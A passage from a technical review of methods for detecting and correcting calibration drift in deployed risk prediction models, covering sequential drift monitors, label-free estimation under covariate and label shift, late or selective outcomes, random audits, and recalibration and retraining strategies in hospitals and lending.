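| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

PITMonitor detected the drift in every stream in which it had not already raised a false alarm, and so did ADWIN. DDM detected the local drift in only 22% of streams.

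The local drift began in part of the input space and spread in three stages. Because it affected only some cases at first, PITMonitor's evidence grew slowly. Its average delay of 1,919 cases took more than three-quarters of the time available. Its estimate of when the drift began was off by 1,839 cases on average, compared with 1 for sudden drift and 7 for gradual drift. In a similar test where drift intensified in stages, the estimate was closer to the strongest stage than to the start in 96% of runs.

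ADWIN was faster and had fewer false alarms in all three scenarios. Its advantage may not carry over to calibration drift, because these simulations changed the relationship the network had learned, which would usually make its errors larger. None made the probabilities wrong while keeping the error rate the same. ADWIN's 0.9% false alarm rate also applies only to 2,500 cases, whereas PITMonitor's 5% limit applies however long it runs.

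PITMonitor becomes less sensitive after a long stable period because its histogram holds so many old ranks that new ones barely change it. After calibration shifts, new cases also join the ranking, so they gradually stop looking unusual. If the evidence doesn't reach the limit before then, the monitor may never signal. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram periodically. The guarantee assumes that the PIT values are independent and come from a single distribution while calibration is stable, so seasonal variation could cause extra false alarms.

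### What would a binary classifier require?

A yes-or-no outcome doesn't have a percentile, so PITMonitor can't use it directly. Arnold and colleagues give a randomized version of the PIT that would work. For a prediction of 10%, the program draws a random number between 0 and 0.9 if the case is negative, and between 0.9 and 1 if it is positive. The numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 if 10% of such cases are positive, but too many fall above 0.9 if 18% are.

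The random draws in this version add noise, so two hospitals with identical records could get alarms at different times. A change in case mix could also trigger an alarm if the model was already miscalibrated. For example, if a model overpredicts only for patients whose predicted risk is above 30% and more of these patients arrive, the distribution of PIT values changes even though the calibration curve doesn't. Farran did not test a binary classifier, so the delays in the table may not apply to one.

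Betting directly on the outcomes avoids the random draws. The likelihood ratio for doubled odds is one such bet, but it may not detect other errors. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) builds e-values for binary predictions from an isotonic calibration curve. An ideal version has power against essentially all deviations from calibration. A monitor based on it could fit the curve to past cases, then bet on the next outcome with the curve's probability instead of the model's. It must place each bet before the outcome is known, because bets from a curve fitted to the same outcomes would win too often.

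Unlike PITMonitor, these bets test whether the model is calibrated now, so they can also flag an old error that everyone has decided to tolerate. If only one direction of error matters, the bets can be one-sided. Valentin uses a one-sided e-value monitor to check a robot's position estimates, and it raises an alarm only when they are overconfident.

### A grouped test that starts afresh each quarter

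Many hospitals review their models at fixed intervals, so they don't need to test after every patient. Ebrahim's grouped test suits this schedule and tolerates a few corrupted records. The hospital sets the boundaries of its risk groups in advance, usually ten, and stores four numbers for each group: the count of patients, the observed events, the expected events and the expected variance. Each new patient changes the numbers for one group, so the hospital can run the test at any time without rereading earlier records.

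In simulations with a 5% level per test, the false alarm rate was 4.7% after 10,000 patients and 5.4% after 100,000. It stayed close to 5% when the monitored patients had a different distribution of risk from the one used to set the boundaries. After 2,000 patients, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of simulated runs.

A total accumulated since deployment can hide recent drift. Suppose each quarter has 5,000 patients and the model is calibrated for the first eight quarters. In the ninth, 425 events occur instead of the predicted 500, the same shortfall as in the earlier example. That shortfall is at least 3.5 standard errors for the quarter alone, but only about 1.2 for all nine quarters combined if every patient's predicted risk is 10%. Ebrahim therefore recommends resetting the sums each month or quarter and testing each period separately.

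Restarting keeps the number of tests small and predictable, but repeated testing still raises the chance of a false alarm. Four quarterly tests at 5% have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and twelve monthly tests have a 46% chance. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the hospital would need a level of about 1.3% for quarterly tests or 0.4% for monthly ones. The disadvantage is that drift that begins early in a quarter will go unreported until the quarter ends. The hospital can test earlier, but each extra test needs its own share of the false alarm rate.

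The table compares the monitors. The delays come from different experiments and calculations, so they don't give a ranking.

| Monitor | What it tests | False alarm guarantee | Data needed | Delay | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM and ADWIN on errors | Whether the error rate has risen | None for DDM; per window for ADWIN | Classifications and outcomes | 27 to 115 cases for ADWIN and 405 to 2,050 for DDM in Farran's regression streams | Wrong probabilities that stay on the same side of the cutoff |
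| Davis's curve and window | Whether calibration error has grown | No proven rate over the whole run | Predictions and outcomes | Depends on the learning rate and the size of the drift | Errors that were there from the start; changes too brief for the curve to follow |
| Calibration CUSUM | Whether a chosen shift or change of slope fits better than perfect calibration | Per step, so a false alarm eventually occurs | Outcomes and predictions that are calibrated at the start | About 37 cases for doubled odds, with false alarms about 230 steps apart | Errors smaller than the chosen one or in another direction |
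| Likelihood-ratio e-values | Whether the model is calibrated | Over the whole run | Predictions and outcomes, with each bet placed before its outcome is known | About 98 cases for doubled odds at 10% risk, or about 550 after 1,000 stable cases | Errors that the bets don't cover; late drift if the bets all start together |
| PITMonitor | Whether the distribution of PIT values has changed | Over the whole run | Predicted distributions and outcomes, or randomized PITs for a classifier | 77 to 1,919 cases in regression streams | Constant miscalibration; brief changes; drift after a long stable period |
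| Grouped test, restarted | Whether the model was calibrated during the period | Per test, so the level must allow for the number of periods | Four sums for each risk group | Until the end of the period; 2,000 patients were enough for a slope of 0.8 | Drift that cancels out within a period |

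## What can be known when outcomes are late, missing or altered by the model?

Suppose better care halves every patient's odds of an event but doesn't change the distribution of recorded inputs. A model that uses only those inputs will produce the same distribution of predictions, so an alarm based only on inputs and predictions will go off as often as it would have without the change. Its chance of detecting the drift therefore equals its false alarm rate, and collecting more inputs and predictions doesn't help.

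The veterans' score came close to this case, since its average prediction barely changed while the event rate fell. Monitoring its inputs would probably have triggered an alarm, but the shifts in those inputs did not seem to explain the drift, so the alarm could have misled investigators about the cause.

Any estimate of calibration made without outcomes therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed and what has stayed the same.

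### Two explanations for the same predictions

The earlier model correctly assigns 5%, 15% and 40% to three groups of 1,000 cases each. A new batch of 3,000 cases arrives without outcomes, and the model assigns 5% to 1,094 of them, 15% to 1,031 and 40% to 875.

If only the mix of cases has changed (covariate shift), the model is still calibrated and about 559 of the new cases are positive. But a fall in prevalence from 20% to 10% under label shift would produce the same batch, with only 300 positives and every prediction too high. The unlabelled data can't distinguish these explanations, so choosing between them requires knowing how the outcome and the inputs are related.

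A broken data pipeline is another possible explanation. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a join (the step that matches records from two tables) fails and the software enters zeros for people who listen as much as ever and are no more likely to leave than before.

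### Estimating prevalence under label shift

The simplest label-free monitor tracks the average prediction. Under label shift, this average moves in the same direction as prevalence, but much less. In the new batch it falls only from 20% to 18.6%, although prevalence has halved.

The size of the movement depends on how far apart the model places the two classes. In the original data, the average prediction was 30.83% among positives and 17.29% among negatives. Label shift leaves both averages alone, so with a new prevalence q,

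average prediction = q × 30.83% + (1−q) × 17.29%

Solving for q gives (18.65 − 17.29)/(30.83 − 17.29), or 10%. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes this estimator and an older one that counts classifications instead of averaging probabilities. If the model flags everyone in the 40% group, it flags two-thirds of positives and a quarter of negatives. It flags 29.2% of the new batch, so q is (29.2 − 25)/(66.7 − 25), again 10%. These are called confusion-matrix methods because the two rates come from a confusion matrix, the table of classifications against outcomes.

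The division magnifies noise. With 3,000 cases, the estimate based on averages has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, even if the original averages are exact. Counting the real outcomes would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points.

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different estimator in 2002, based on expectation-maximization. It looks for the prevalence that makes the observed predictions most likely:

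1. Start with the original prevalence as the estimate.
2. Correct every prediction for the current estimate, using the label shift formula.
3. Average the corrected predictions. The result is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.

In the new batch, the estimate starts at 20% and falls to 18.6%, 17.5% and 16.6% in the first three rounds. It is about 13% after ten rounds and 11.1% after twenty, and settles at 10%. The procedure also corrects the predictions, which end at 2.3%, 7.3% and 22.9% for the three groups. These are the true rates if the change was label shift.

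*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) points out that expectation-maximization needs a model that was calibrated before the shift. In Moreo's experiments on a white wine quality dataset, expectation-maximization's prevalence estimates were off by an average of 4.1 percentage points with logistic regression and 12.5 points with naive Bayes, which is known for poor calibration. Recalibrating naive Bayes first reduced its error to 5.4 points.

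Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that relies less on calibration. It first estimates prevalence by treating the model's most confident classifications as correct, then updates the estimate after each remaining case, in order of confidence. It consistently beat expectation-maximization in their tests on two datasets of small images. But the method counts each case only as its more likely class, so it suits accurate classifiers better than risk models. It would count no positives for the three-group model, whose highest prediction is 40%.

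### What the estimators report after other changes

The next table shows three estimates of the event rate for changes from the earlier comparison. The third column is the plain average of the predictions, and the last two are calculated assuming label shift.

| Change | Actual event rate | Average prediction | Estimate from class averages | Expectation-maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: prevalence falls from 20% to 10% | 10% | 18.6% | 10% | 10% |
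| Case mix narrows to 500, 2,000 and 500 cases | 17.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| A treatment halves everyone's odds | 11.9% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| New equipment adds 0.5 to every predicted log-odds | 20% | 27.6% | 76% | 68% |

The average prediction is right when only the case mix changes, and the other two estimates are right only under label shift. None of the three reflects the effect of the treatment. The new equipment distorts the estimates most. Someone who trusted the estimate of 76% would multiply every patient's odds by about 13, when the right factor is 0.61.

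A simple check is to compare several estimators, because under label shift they should agree apart from chance. After the equipment change, the method that counts cases above 30% still gives 20%, since no group has crossed that cutoff. This differs from the 76%, which shows that something other than label shift has happened. Agreement proves little, though, because after the treatment all the estimators give the same wrong answer of 20%.

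*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) found that no existing prevalence estimator was robust to every type of shift simulated in its experiments.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Importance weighting makes old cases with known outcomes resemble the new ones. Each old case gets a weight equal to the frequency of its inputs in the new data divided by their frequency in the old data. The analyst then calculates calibration, or any other measure, on the weighted cases. With many inputs, the analyst can't count these frequencies directly, so a common method is to train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones and derive the weights from its probabilities.

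This can reveal miscalibration caused by a change in the mix of cases. In the earlier example, a model gives 20% to a mixed group of men and women, and men's share of the group rises from half to 80%. Each man in the old data then gets a weight of 1.6 and each woman 0.4. The weighted event rate is 26%, so before any new outcomes arrive, the analyst can tell that the model now underpredicts. But the method assumes that the risk for men and the risk for women have stayed the same, and it can't detect a change in either.

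Leest and colleagues measured what happens when this assumption fails by estimating a churn model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positives that the model flags. The table gives the average error of three estimates. Optimal transport assumes the opposite of importance weighting, that the recorded inputs have changed but the people and their outcomes have not.

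| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join zeroed the activity of half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was nearly perfect when behavior changed. After the failed join, it was worse than reporting the old score because it treated active users with zeroed records as inactive users about to leave.

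To correct for this, they reproduce each known fault in the old data. For example, if age is missing for 60% of current users, they delete it for a random 60% of old users and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then weight the old users to match the current ones on fields the fault did not affect, run the model, and compare its predictions with the old outcomes. With missing data in the churn model, this method's average error in the estimated AUC was 0.055, compared with 0.071 for importance weighting alone and 0.151 for assuming no change. For a loan default model, the errors were 0.012, 0.021 and 0.028, in the same order.

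These results depend on records of faults, such as a flag for each failed join. Hospitals have good reason to keep such records anyway, since missing and late inputs tended to precede or accompany the loss of performance in Kopanitsa's four systems. Most of the experiments also assumed that someone had identified every fault. The errors grew when four faults occurred together and only some were known.

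In a twelve-week illustration, the combined estimate was closer to the truth on average than importance weighting, but it missed a sharp fall in the churn model's performance in week 8. The churn rate had nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish why, but their method would miss a change in baseline risk in just this way.

### Estimating performance from the model's own confidence

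Other methods use the model's probabilities to estimate its accuracy. If the model gives a case a 15% probability of being positive and classifies it as negative, the classification should be correct 85% of the time. The expected accuracy is therefore the average probability of the predicted class. For the original 3,000 cases, it is (95% + 85% + 60%)/3, or 80%, which matches the actual accuracy at a 50% cutoff.

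The calculation assumes calibration, so it fails when calibration has drifted. If everyone's odds double and the inputs stay the same, the estimated accuracy stays at 80% while the actual accuracy falls to 69%. Using the method to check calibration would be circular, because it estimates the number of positives by summing the predictions. That sum is also the expected count in the O:E ratio, so the estimated ratio is always 1.

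Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers of these methods correct the probabilities on labelled data from the original setting. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fit a separate correction for each class, because a network trained on unbalanced data tends to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They tested this on 197 shifts in two sets of everyday images and one of skin lesions. The separate corrections reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points, averaged over four existing methods, and from 4.5 to 2.9 points for the method that was most accurate after correction. The average error in estimated AUC fell from 9.2 to 6.0 points.

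An error of 6 points in the AUC is larger than most of the declines in Kopanitsa's four systems, so such an estimate could not have shown whether they drifted. The errors also grow when prevalence changes. When the test images came only from the two rarest of ten classes, the estimated accuracy was off by 21.7 points even with the separate corrections. Correcting the probabilities on old data removes the miscalibration present at that time, but not any that has developed since.

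### Three problems with one solution

Moreo proves that calibrating a model for new data, estimating the new prevalence and predicting the model's accuracy are equivalent problems. A perfect method for any one of them would solve the other two.

- From calibration to prevalence: average the calibrated probabilities.
- From prevalence to calibration: collect the cases with the same score and estimate the prevalence among them. That prevalence is the calibrated probability for the score.
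- From accuracy to prevalence: split the cases by predicted class. Suppose the three-group model flags the 40% group. Its accuracy is 40% among the flagged third of cases and 90% among the rest. Prevalence is therefore 40% of one-third plus 10% of two-thirds, or 20%.
- From calibration to accuracy: calibrate the flagged and unflagged cases separately, then add up the expected number of correct classifications in each.

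Because of this equivalence, a team can't avoid the limit on label-free detection by choosing an easier target. A method that could always predict accuracy without outcomes could also recalibrate the model without them, which is impossible when baseline risk changes unseen. The proofs require a method that works on every subset of cases, including all those with one particular score, which is much more than an estimate of overall prevalence can do.

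Moreo adapted methods from each field to the other two problems. To simulate covariate shift, he trained language models on one set of reviews, such as film reviews, and gradually mixed in reviews from another source. To simulate label shift, he varied the prevalence in ten tabular datasets from 0% to 100%. Each test sample had 250 cases.

Under label shift, expectation-maximization with prior recalibration had the best average rank for calibration among the 16 methods, and ordinary logistic recalibration on the old data did much worse. Under covariate shift, the same logistic recalibration did better than all four specialized calibration methods that Moreo used as references.

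The results for estimating prevalence almost reversed between the two types of shift. TransCal, a calibration method built for covariate shift, was the best of the 13 estimators under covariate shift and the worst under label shift. The standard label shift estimators did worse under covariate shift than counting the model's classifications. Difference of confidences did fairly well on most tasks. This method uses artificial samples to estimate how changes in average confidence relate to changes in accuracy. In these experiments, the samples varied in prevalence when the test was for label shift, so the method benefited from advance information about the type of shift.

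### An alarm without labels

An estimate of current performance doesn't become an alarm until someone controls its errors over time. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt a monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas had designed for labelled data:

1. Train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case.
2. On labelled data, choose a cutoff for the predicted error that separates cases with large true errors from the rest, with few mistakes.
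3. In use, track the share of cases above the cutoff.
4. Signal when a lower bound on the share of large errors, valid at all times at once, exceeds its original level.

The monitor only needs the second model to put most large errors above the cutoff, so the model's predictions can be inaccurate. In tests on four tabular datasets, the second model explained 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, but the monitor still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67% of the shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

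Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on census data from one US state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The shift began at case 3,300, and the average alarm came at case 3,727.

The false alarm guarantee covers the whole run, but it holds only if the share of cases that the second model wrongly places above the cutoff doesn't grow after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in realistic settings. The alarm can still miss drift. It uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a change in baseline risk that leaves them unchanged. It also tracks errors rather than calibration, so it can miss drift that makes the probabilities wrong without increasing errors.

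### When outcomes arrive late

Outcomes eventually become available for most deployed models. A bank may learn of fraud only when a customer complains or disputes a charge, and may learn of a loan default months after lending the money. In Leest and colleagues' churn example, the outcome is known 37 days after the prediction.

The delay in outcomes can matter more than the choice of monitor. A hospital that treats 100 patients a day and predicts death within 30 days will have treated 3,000 patients after a change before it has complete outcomes for the first day's group. By comparison, the calibration CUSUM needed only 37 cases to detect doubled odds in simulation.

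Outcomes that arrive early are also unrepresentative. Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 loans a 10% risk of default within a year, and defaults occur evenly over the year. After six months, 50 borrowers have defaulted and, say, 150 have repaid in full. If the lender counts every open loan as good, the default rate is 5% and the model seems to overpredict by a factor of two. If it counts only closed loans, the rate is 25% and the model seems to underpredict by a factor of 2.5.

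Leest and colleagues had this problem with their loan data, which covered only closed loans. Recent loans appeared only if they had closed early, so the researchers limited their tests to the first 24 months of the evaluation period.

The safest solution is to check the model's predictions for a group of loans only after all of them are a year old. The lender can check earlier by comparing the 50 defaults with the number expected by month six, which is also 50. This assumes that the timing of defaults has not changed. If a recession makes people default sooner, the model will seem to underpredict even if the yearly total stays the same.

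### When only some outcomes are visible

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If it uses the three-group model and rejects the 40% group, it sees outcomes only for the 5% and 15% groups. Its records would not show whether the risk in the rejected group had doubled or halved.

The visible cases also give a poor measure of discrimination. The AUC is 0.64 among accepted applicants, compared with 0.74 among all applicants. A lender that adopts the model and compares its AUC on accepted loans with the published value will see a drop, even though the model is as good as before.

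Human exceptions can mislead even more. Suppose loan officers approve 100 applicants from the 40% group because they know something favorable about them, such as a secure job that the application form doesn't record. If 20 of them default, the model seems to have overpredicted by a factor of two. But this default rate doesn't apply to the other 900 applicants, who lack that advantage. If the lender lowered everyone's predicted risk, it would accept people whose risk is 40% or more.

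In hospitals, a prediction can affect which outcomes staff discover. If staff test every patient who triggers an alert but only half of the others, they will miss up to half of the positives among those others. The model will then appear to overpredict low risks, while its high predictions look accurate.

A chest pain tool in Manchester shows how to prevent this. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to study T-MACS, which estimates the probability of an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack, from symptoms, a heart tracing and a blood test. Patients with a probability below 2% may go home. When hospitals first introduced the tool, they had to give every patient two blood tests three hours apart, whatever the prediction. The researchers also planned to search national hospital and death records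 for events within 30 days, which would reveal heart attacks treated elsewhere.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can look wrong because the warning it triggered helped prevent the outcome. Reynard and colleagues expect T-MACS to lose accuracy partly because using it changes the mix of patients and how the predictors relate to the outcome. Their article is a study plan, so it doesn't report how large the effect is.

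The three-group model shows how large it could be. Suppose its predictions are the correct risks without treatment, staff treat everyone in the 40% group, and the treatment halves their risk. Then 400 events occur instead of the predicted 600, and the slope drops to 0.53, as in the earlier comparison of nine changes. A monitor would report that the model is badly overconfident, even though its predictions were right and the treatment prevented 200 events.

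Machine learning researchers call predictions like these performative. Recalibrating them on the observed outcomes can do harm. The recalibrated model would give the treated group a risk of 20%. If staff treat only patients above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and 400 of its members would have the event instead of 200. The next review would find that the model underpredicts and would raise the figure to 40% again.

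To avoid this cycle, the hospital has to decide which risk the model should predict. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the risk without treatment, while a manager planning beds needs the risk under current care, for which 20% is correct.

To estimate risk without treatment, the hospital can look at untreated patients. Most of them have low predictions, so their overall event rate is not very informative, but the hospital can group them by prediction and compare each group's event rate with its predicted risk. Suppose a staff shortage leaves 200 random patients in the 40% group untreated. If the model is still calibrated, about 80 of them should have the event.

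The comparison fails if doctors choose whom to treat using information that the model lacks. Half the patients in the 40% group might have a true risk of 20% and the other half a risk of 60%, and an experienced doctor might tell them apart at the bedside. If she treats only the higher-risk half, the untreated half will have an event rate of 20%, and the model will again seem to overpredict.

A hospital can also adjust for the treatment. If a trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, the hospital should expect 200 events among 1,000 treated patients with a predicted risk of 40%. The check then relies on the trial's estimate of the treatment's effect, but that effect may be different in the hospital's patients.

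### Small random audits

Collecting outcomes for a few randomly chosen cases can answer questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. For the batch of 3,000 cases with two explanations, an analyst could establish the outcomes of 200 cases chosen at random. About 37 should be positive if only the case mix changed, and about 20 under label shift, a difference of three to four standard errors.

A lender can learn about the applicants it rejects by accepting a small random share of them. Suppose it would reject 5,000 people a quarter, each with a predicted risk of 40%, but lends to a random 2% of them. Of these 100 borrowers, 40 should default, with a standard error of 4.9. If their true odds of default have halved, only about 25 will default, which is three standard errors below the prediction. A true rate of 35% would be hard to distinguish from chance in one quarter, but a year of these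 loans would halve the standard error of the rate.

To estimate calibration for all applicants, the lender has to count each audited loan 50 times, because it represents 50 rejected applicants. At $1,000 per default, the audit's 40 expected defaults cost $40,000 a quarter, minus the interest from the borrowers who repay. The lender can reduce this cost by making smaller loans or by sampling mostly from applicants just above the cutoff, as long as it records each applicant's chance of selection.

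Hospitals can't withhold an effective treatment to check a model. If nobody knows whether showing the score helps patients, a hospital can hide the score for a random share of patients, or introduce it on different wards in random order, and then compare outcomes. It can also randomize who gets tested instead of who gets treated, for example by giving a full diagnostic workup to a random sample of patients who didn't trigger an alert.

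Such an audit has to be large when events are rare. Among 500 patients with a 1% risk of a missed heart attack, we would expect five events, and ten or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the risk had doubled to 2%, an audit of this size would find ten or more only about half the time.

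## Which repair fits which kind of drift?

Once a hospital or lender has outcomes for enough recent cases, it can correct the model's probabilities. The right repair depends on the kind of drift and on how many outcomes are available. The calibration intercept, slope, curve and AUC help to identify the kind of drift. The table lists the options in order of how much data they need.

| Repair | Numbers to estimate | When it fits | Effect on AUC |
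|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | One | All predictions are too high or too low by a similar amount in log-odds | None |
| Refit intercept and slope | Two | Predictions are also too extreme or too cautious | None if the slope is positive |
| Fit a flexible calibration map | Several or many | The calibration curve bends, but risk still rises with the score | Usually a small loss from ties |
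| Retrain the model | At least one per input | The inputs' weights have changed and the ranking has worsened | Can rise or fall |

The 2023 guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises measuring a model's performance on new data before changing it. When discrimination is still good, simple recalibration often improves calibration about as much as more complex revisions, according to the systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*.

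When a broken input causes the drift, fixing the input is better than any of these repairs. If new laboratory equipment shifts its readings and this raises every predicted log-odds by 0.5, the hospital should correct the readings. If it recalibrated the model instead, the probabilities would be wrong again as soon as someone fixed the equipment.

### Shifting the intercept and changing the slope

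The simplest repair adds a constant to every predicted log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + a

Here a is the calibration intercept, estimated with the slope fixed at 1. In the earlier example of falling prevalence, a is −0.75, so a prediction of 30% becomes 17%.

The second repair also changes the spread:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Here a and b come from the same regression as the calibration slope. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.7, a prediction of 80% falls to 62% and one of 5% rises to 7%.

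Neither repair changes the AUC if b is positive, because both keep the cases in the same order. An analyst who mistakenly added 0.75 instead of subtracting it would get the same AUC, so the AUC cannot show whether the repair worked.

The intercept and slope can't show it either if the analyst recalculates them on the cases used for the repair, because the regression forces them to be exactly 0 and 1 on those cases. A valid check needs later cases, or at least cases held out from the fit.

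The AUC can still move slightly when a study pools predictions from before and after an update. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, repeatedly recalibrated a model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients. Its pooled AUC was 0.755, compared with 0.758 without updates. Each update preserved the order of the patients it applied to, but not their order relative to patients from other periods.

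### Flexible maps and retraining

A flexible map, such as an isotonic curve, can correct errors that differ along the range of predictions. It needs enough outcomes in each part of that range, and it can't repair a bad ranking. *VX-One* (2026) describes a classifier with an AUC of only 0.56 after strong concept drift. Even the best map that preserved the order of the scores left 26% of cases misclassified. A map that ignored the order did better only because it relearned the outcomes of the test cases.

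Any map can also go out of date. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a text classifier on messages converted to capital letters, which raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.170 to 0.260. A map fitted to the original text lowered the ECE to 0.169, and one fitted to the capitalized text lowered it to 0.116. An old map can even make calibration worse. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), temperature scaling raised the ECE of image models under severe shifts, by 0.034 in one case.

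Retraining is the only option in the table that can recover lost discrimination. It also has the most ways to go wrong, because a model fitted to too few recent outcomes overfits to their noise.

### Why is the new prevalence not enough?

A bank may have a forecast of how many of its borrowers will default without knowing which ones. It can then adjust the model so that the average prediction matches the forecast. Tasche shows that this problem has no unique solution, because many sets of probabilities have the same average. He compares several methods:

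- Scaling multiplies every probability by the same number and caps the results at 100%.
- The label shift correction, derived earlier, multiplies all the odds by the same number.
- AUC-preserving methods require the average to match the forecast and the AUC to stay the same. One version chooses a and b in the second formula above to meet both conditions. Without outcomes, it has to use the AUC implied by the new probabilities themselves.

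In Tasche's example, the default rate rises from 1% to 5%. Borrowers have scores from 0 to 16, and the new borrowers' scores are lower on average but much more spread out. The table gives the probabilities that follow from his setup for four of the 17 scores.

| Score | Original model | Scaling | Label shift correction | AUC-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 7.3% |
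| 12 | 12.7% | 36% | 43% | 22% |
| 15 | 47% | 100% | 82% | 41% |
| **Average for new borrowers** | 1.9% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The predicted default risk for a borrower with a score of 12 is 36%, 43% or 22%, depending on the method. The AUC-preserving method lowers the prediction for a score of 15, although defaults have become five times as common. Its slope is about 0.52, so it moves high and low predictions closer together.

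The choice also affects how much capital a bank must hold. Required capital generally rises with default risk, but less steeply at higher risks, so a portfolio with a few very risky borrowers can need less than one with the same average risk spread evenly. Tasche uses the square root of each default probability as a simple stand-in for such a rule. The average square root is 0.132 with scaling, 0.160 with the label shift correction and 0.192 with the AUC-preserving method. Another method that also matches both the average default probability and the AUC gives 0.179, so matching both doesn't determine the result.

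Tasche favors the AUC-preserving methods because they are suitably cautious about capital, but that doesn't make their probabilities correct. AUC normally rises when scores become more spread out, so holding it at 0.80 here assumes that the relationship between score and default has become much weaker. Outcomes for 100 borrowers with a score of 12 would test this assumption, since about 22 should default under the AUC-preserving method and 43 under the label shift correction. A sample of that size would not reliably distinguish 36 defaults from 43.

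The label shift correction can move predictions in the wrong direction on real data. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of American high school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The share of students reporting a suicide attempt in the past year rose from 8.6% in 2015 to 9.5% in 2023, so the correction would have raised every prediction. But the score already overpredicted in 2023, with a calibration intercept of −0.15. The students' other answers had shifted toward higher risk, which raised the average prediction by more than the increase in attempts. The correction would have moved the intercept further from zero, to about −0.26.

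### What have studies of updating found?

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared five strategies for updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model to patients from 2007 to 2009 and tested it on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second. One of the strategies, closed testing, uses a series of statistical tests to choose whether to keep the model, recalibrate it or refit it.

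| Strategy | AUC, slope with quarterly updates | AUC, slope with updates every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603, 0.79 | 0.603, 0.79 |
| Shift the intercept | 0.605, 0.76 | 0.605, 0.76 |
| Refit intercept and slope | 0.601, 0.77 | 0.605, 0.80 |
| Closed testing | 0.575, 0.12 | 0.602, 0.58 |
| Refit all coefficients | 0.570, 0.02 | 0.601, 0.57 |

Quarterly recalibration of either kind did best, with a Brier score of 0.113, compared with 0.118 for never updating. Refitting every quarter was no better than never updating, because a quarter had only about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 coefficients. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, one of the risk factors. When each refit also used the previous seven quarters, the model's AUC recovered to 0.602 and its calibration slope to 0.76.

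After quarterly intercept updates, the study reports a calibration intercept of −0.47 and a slope of 0.76. The published figures are consistent with an intercept estimated jointly with the slope. Together, the two values imply that patients predicted at 13% had a risk of about 13%, so the average prediction was right and the negative intercept does not indicate serious overprediction.

The strategies also had the advantage of using outcomes that no hospital would have known yet, because each update used one-year outcomes from one quarter's patients and was then tested on the next quarter's patients. Levy and colleagues waited for their 28-day follow-up to end before each update and found that skipping the wait gave overly optimistic results.

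Updating can also make a calibrated model worse. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method improved calibration when event rates rose or fell, and quarterly updates generally worked better than a single update. When the event rate stayed constant, updating left the calibration intercept further from 0 and the slope further from 1 than not updating did.

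Intercept updates were not enough when the simulation introduced a new treatment that was missing from the original model. In the version that followed mostly the same people, refitting and a Bayesian method that combines the old coefficients with the new data gave a C-index 0.03 to 0.07 higher than intercept updates did. But in a version with less data and a second group eligible for treatment, refitting was at first possible in only 5% of the simulated datasets.

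The same study shows the danger of recalibrating to a temporary change. The researchers updated a model of the risk of catching and dying from COVID-19 in Britain. They re-estimated its baseline risk on data from August to October 2020, then tested it on the winter wave. The recalibrated model severely underpredicted risk, with a calibration intercept of 3.16, compared with 0.56 for the original model. Refitting the model gave an intercept of −0.04, probably partly because the refitted model used regional case rates as an input, which the recalibrated model could not.

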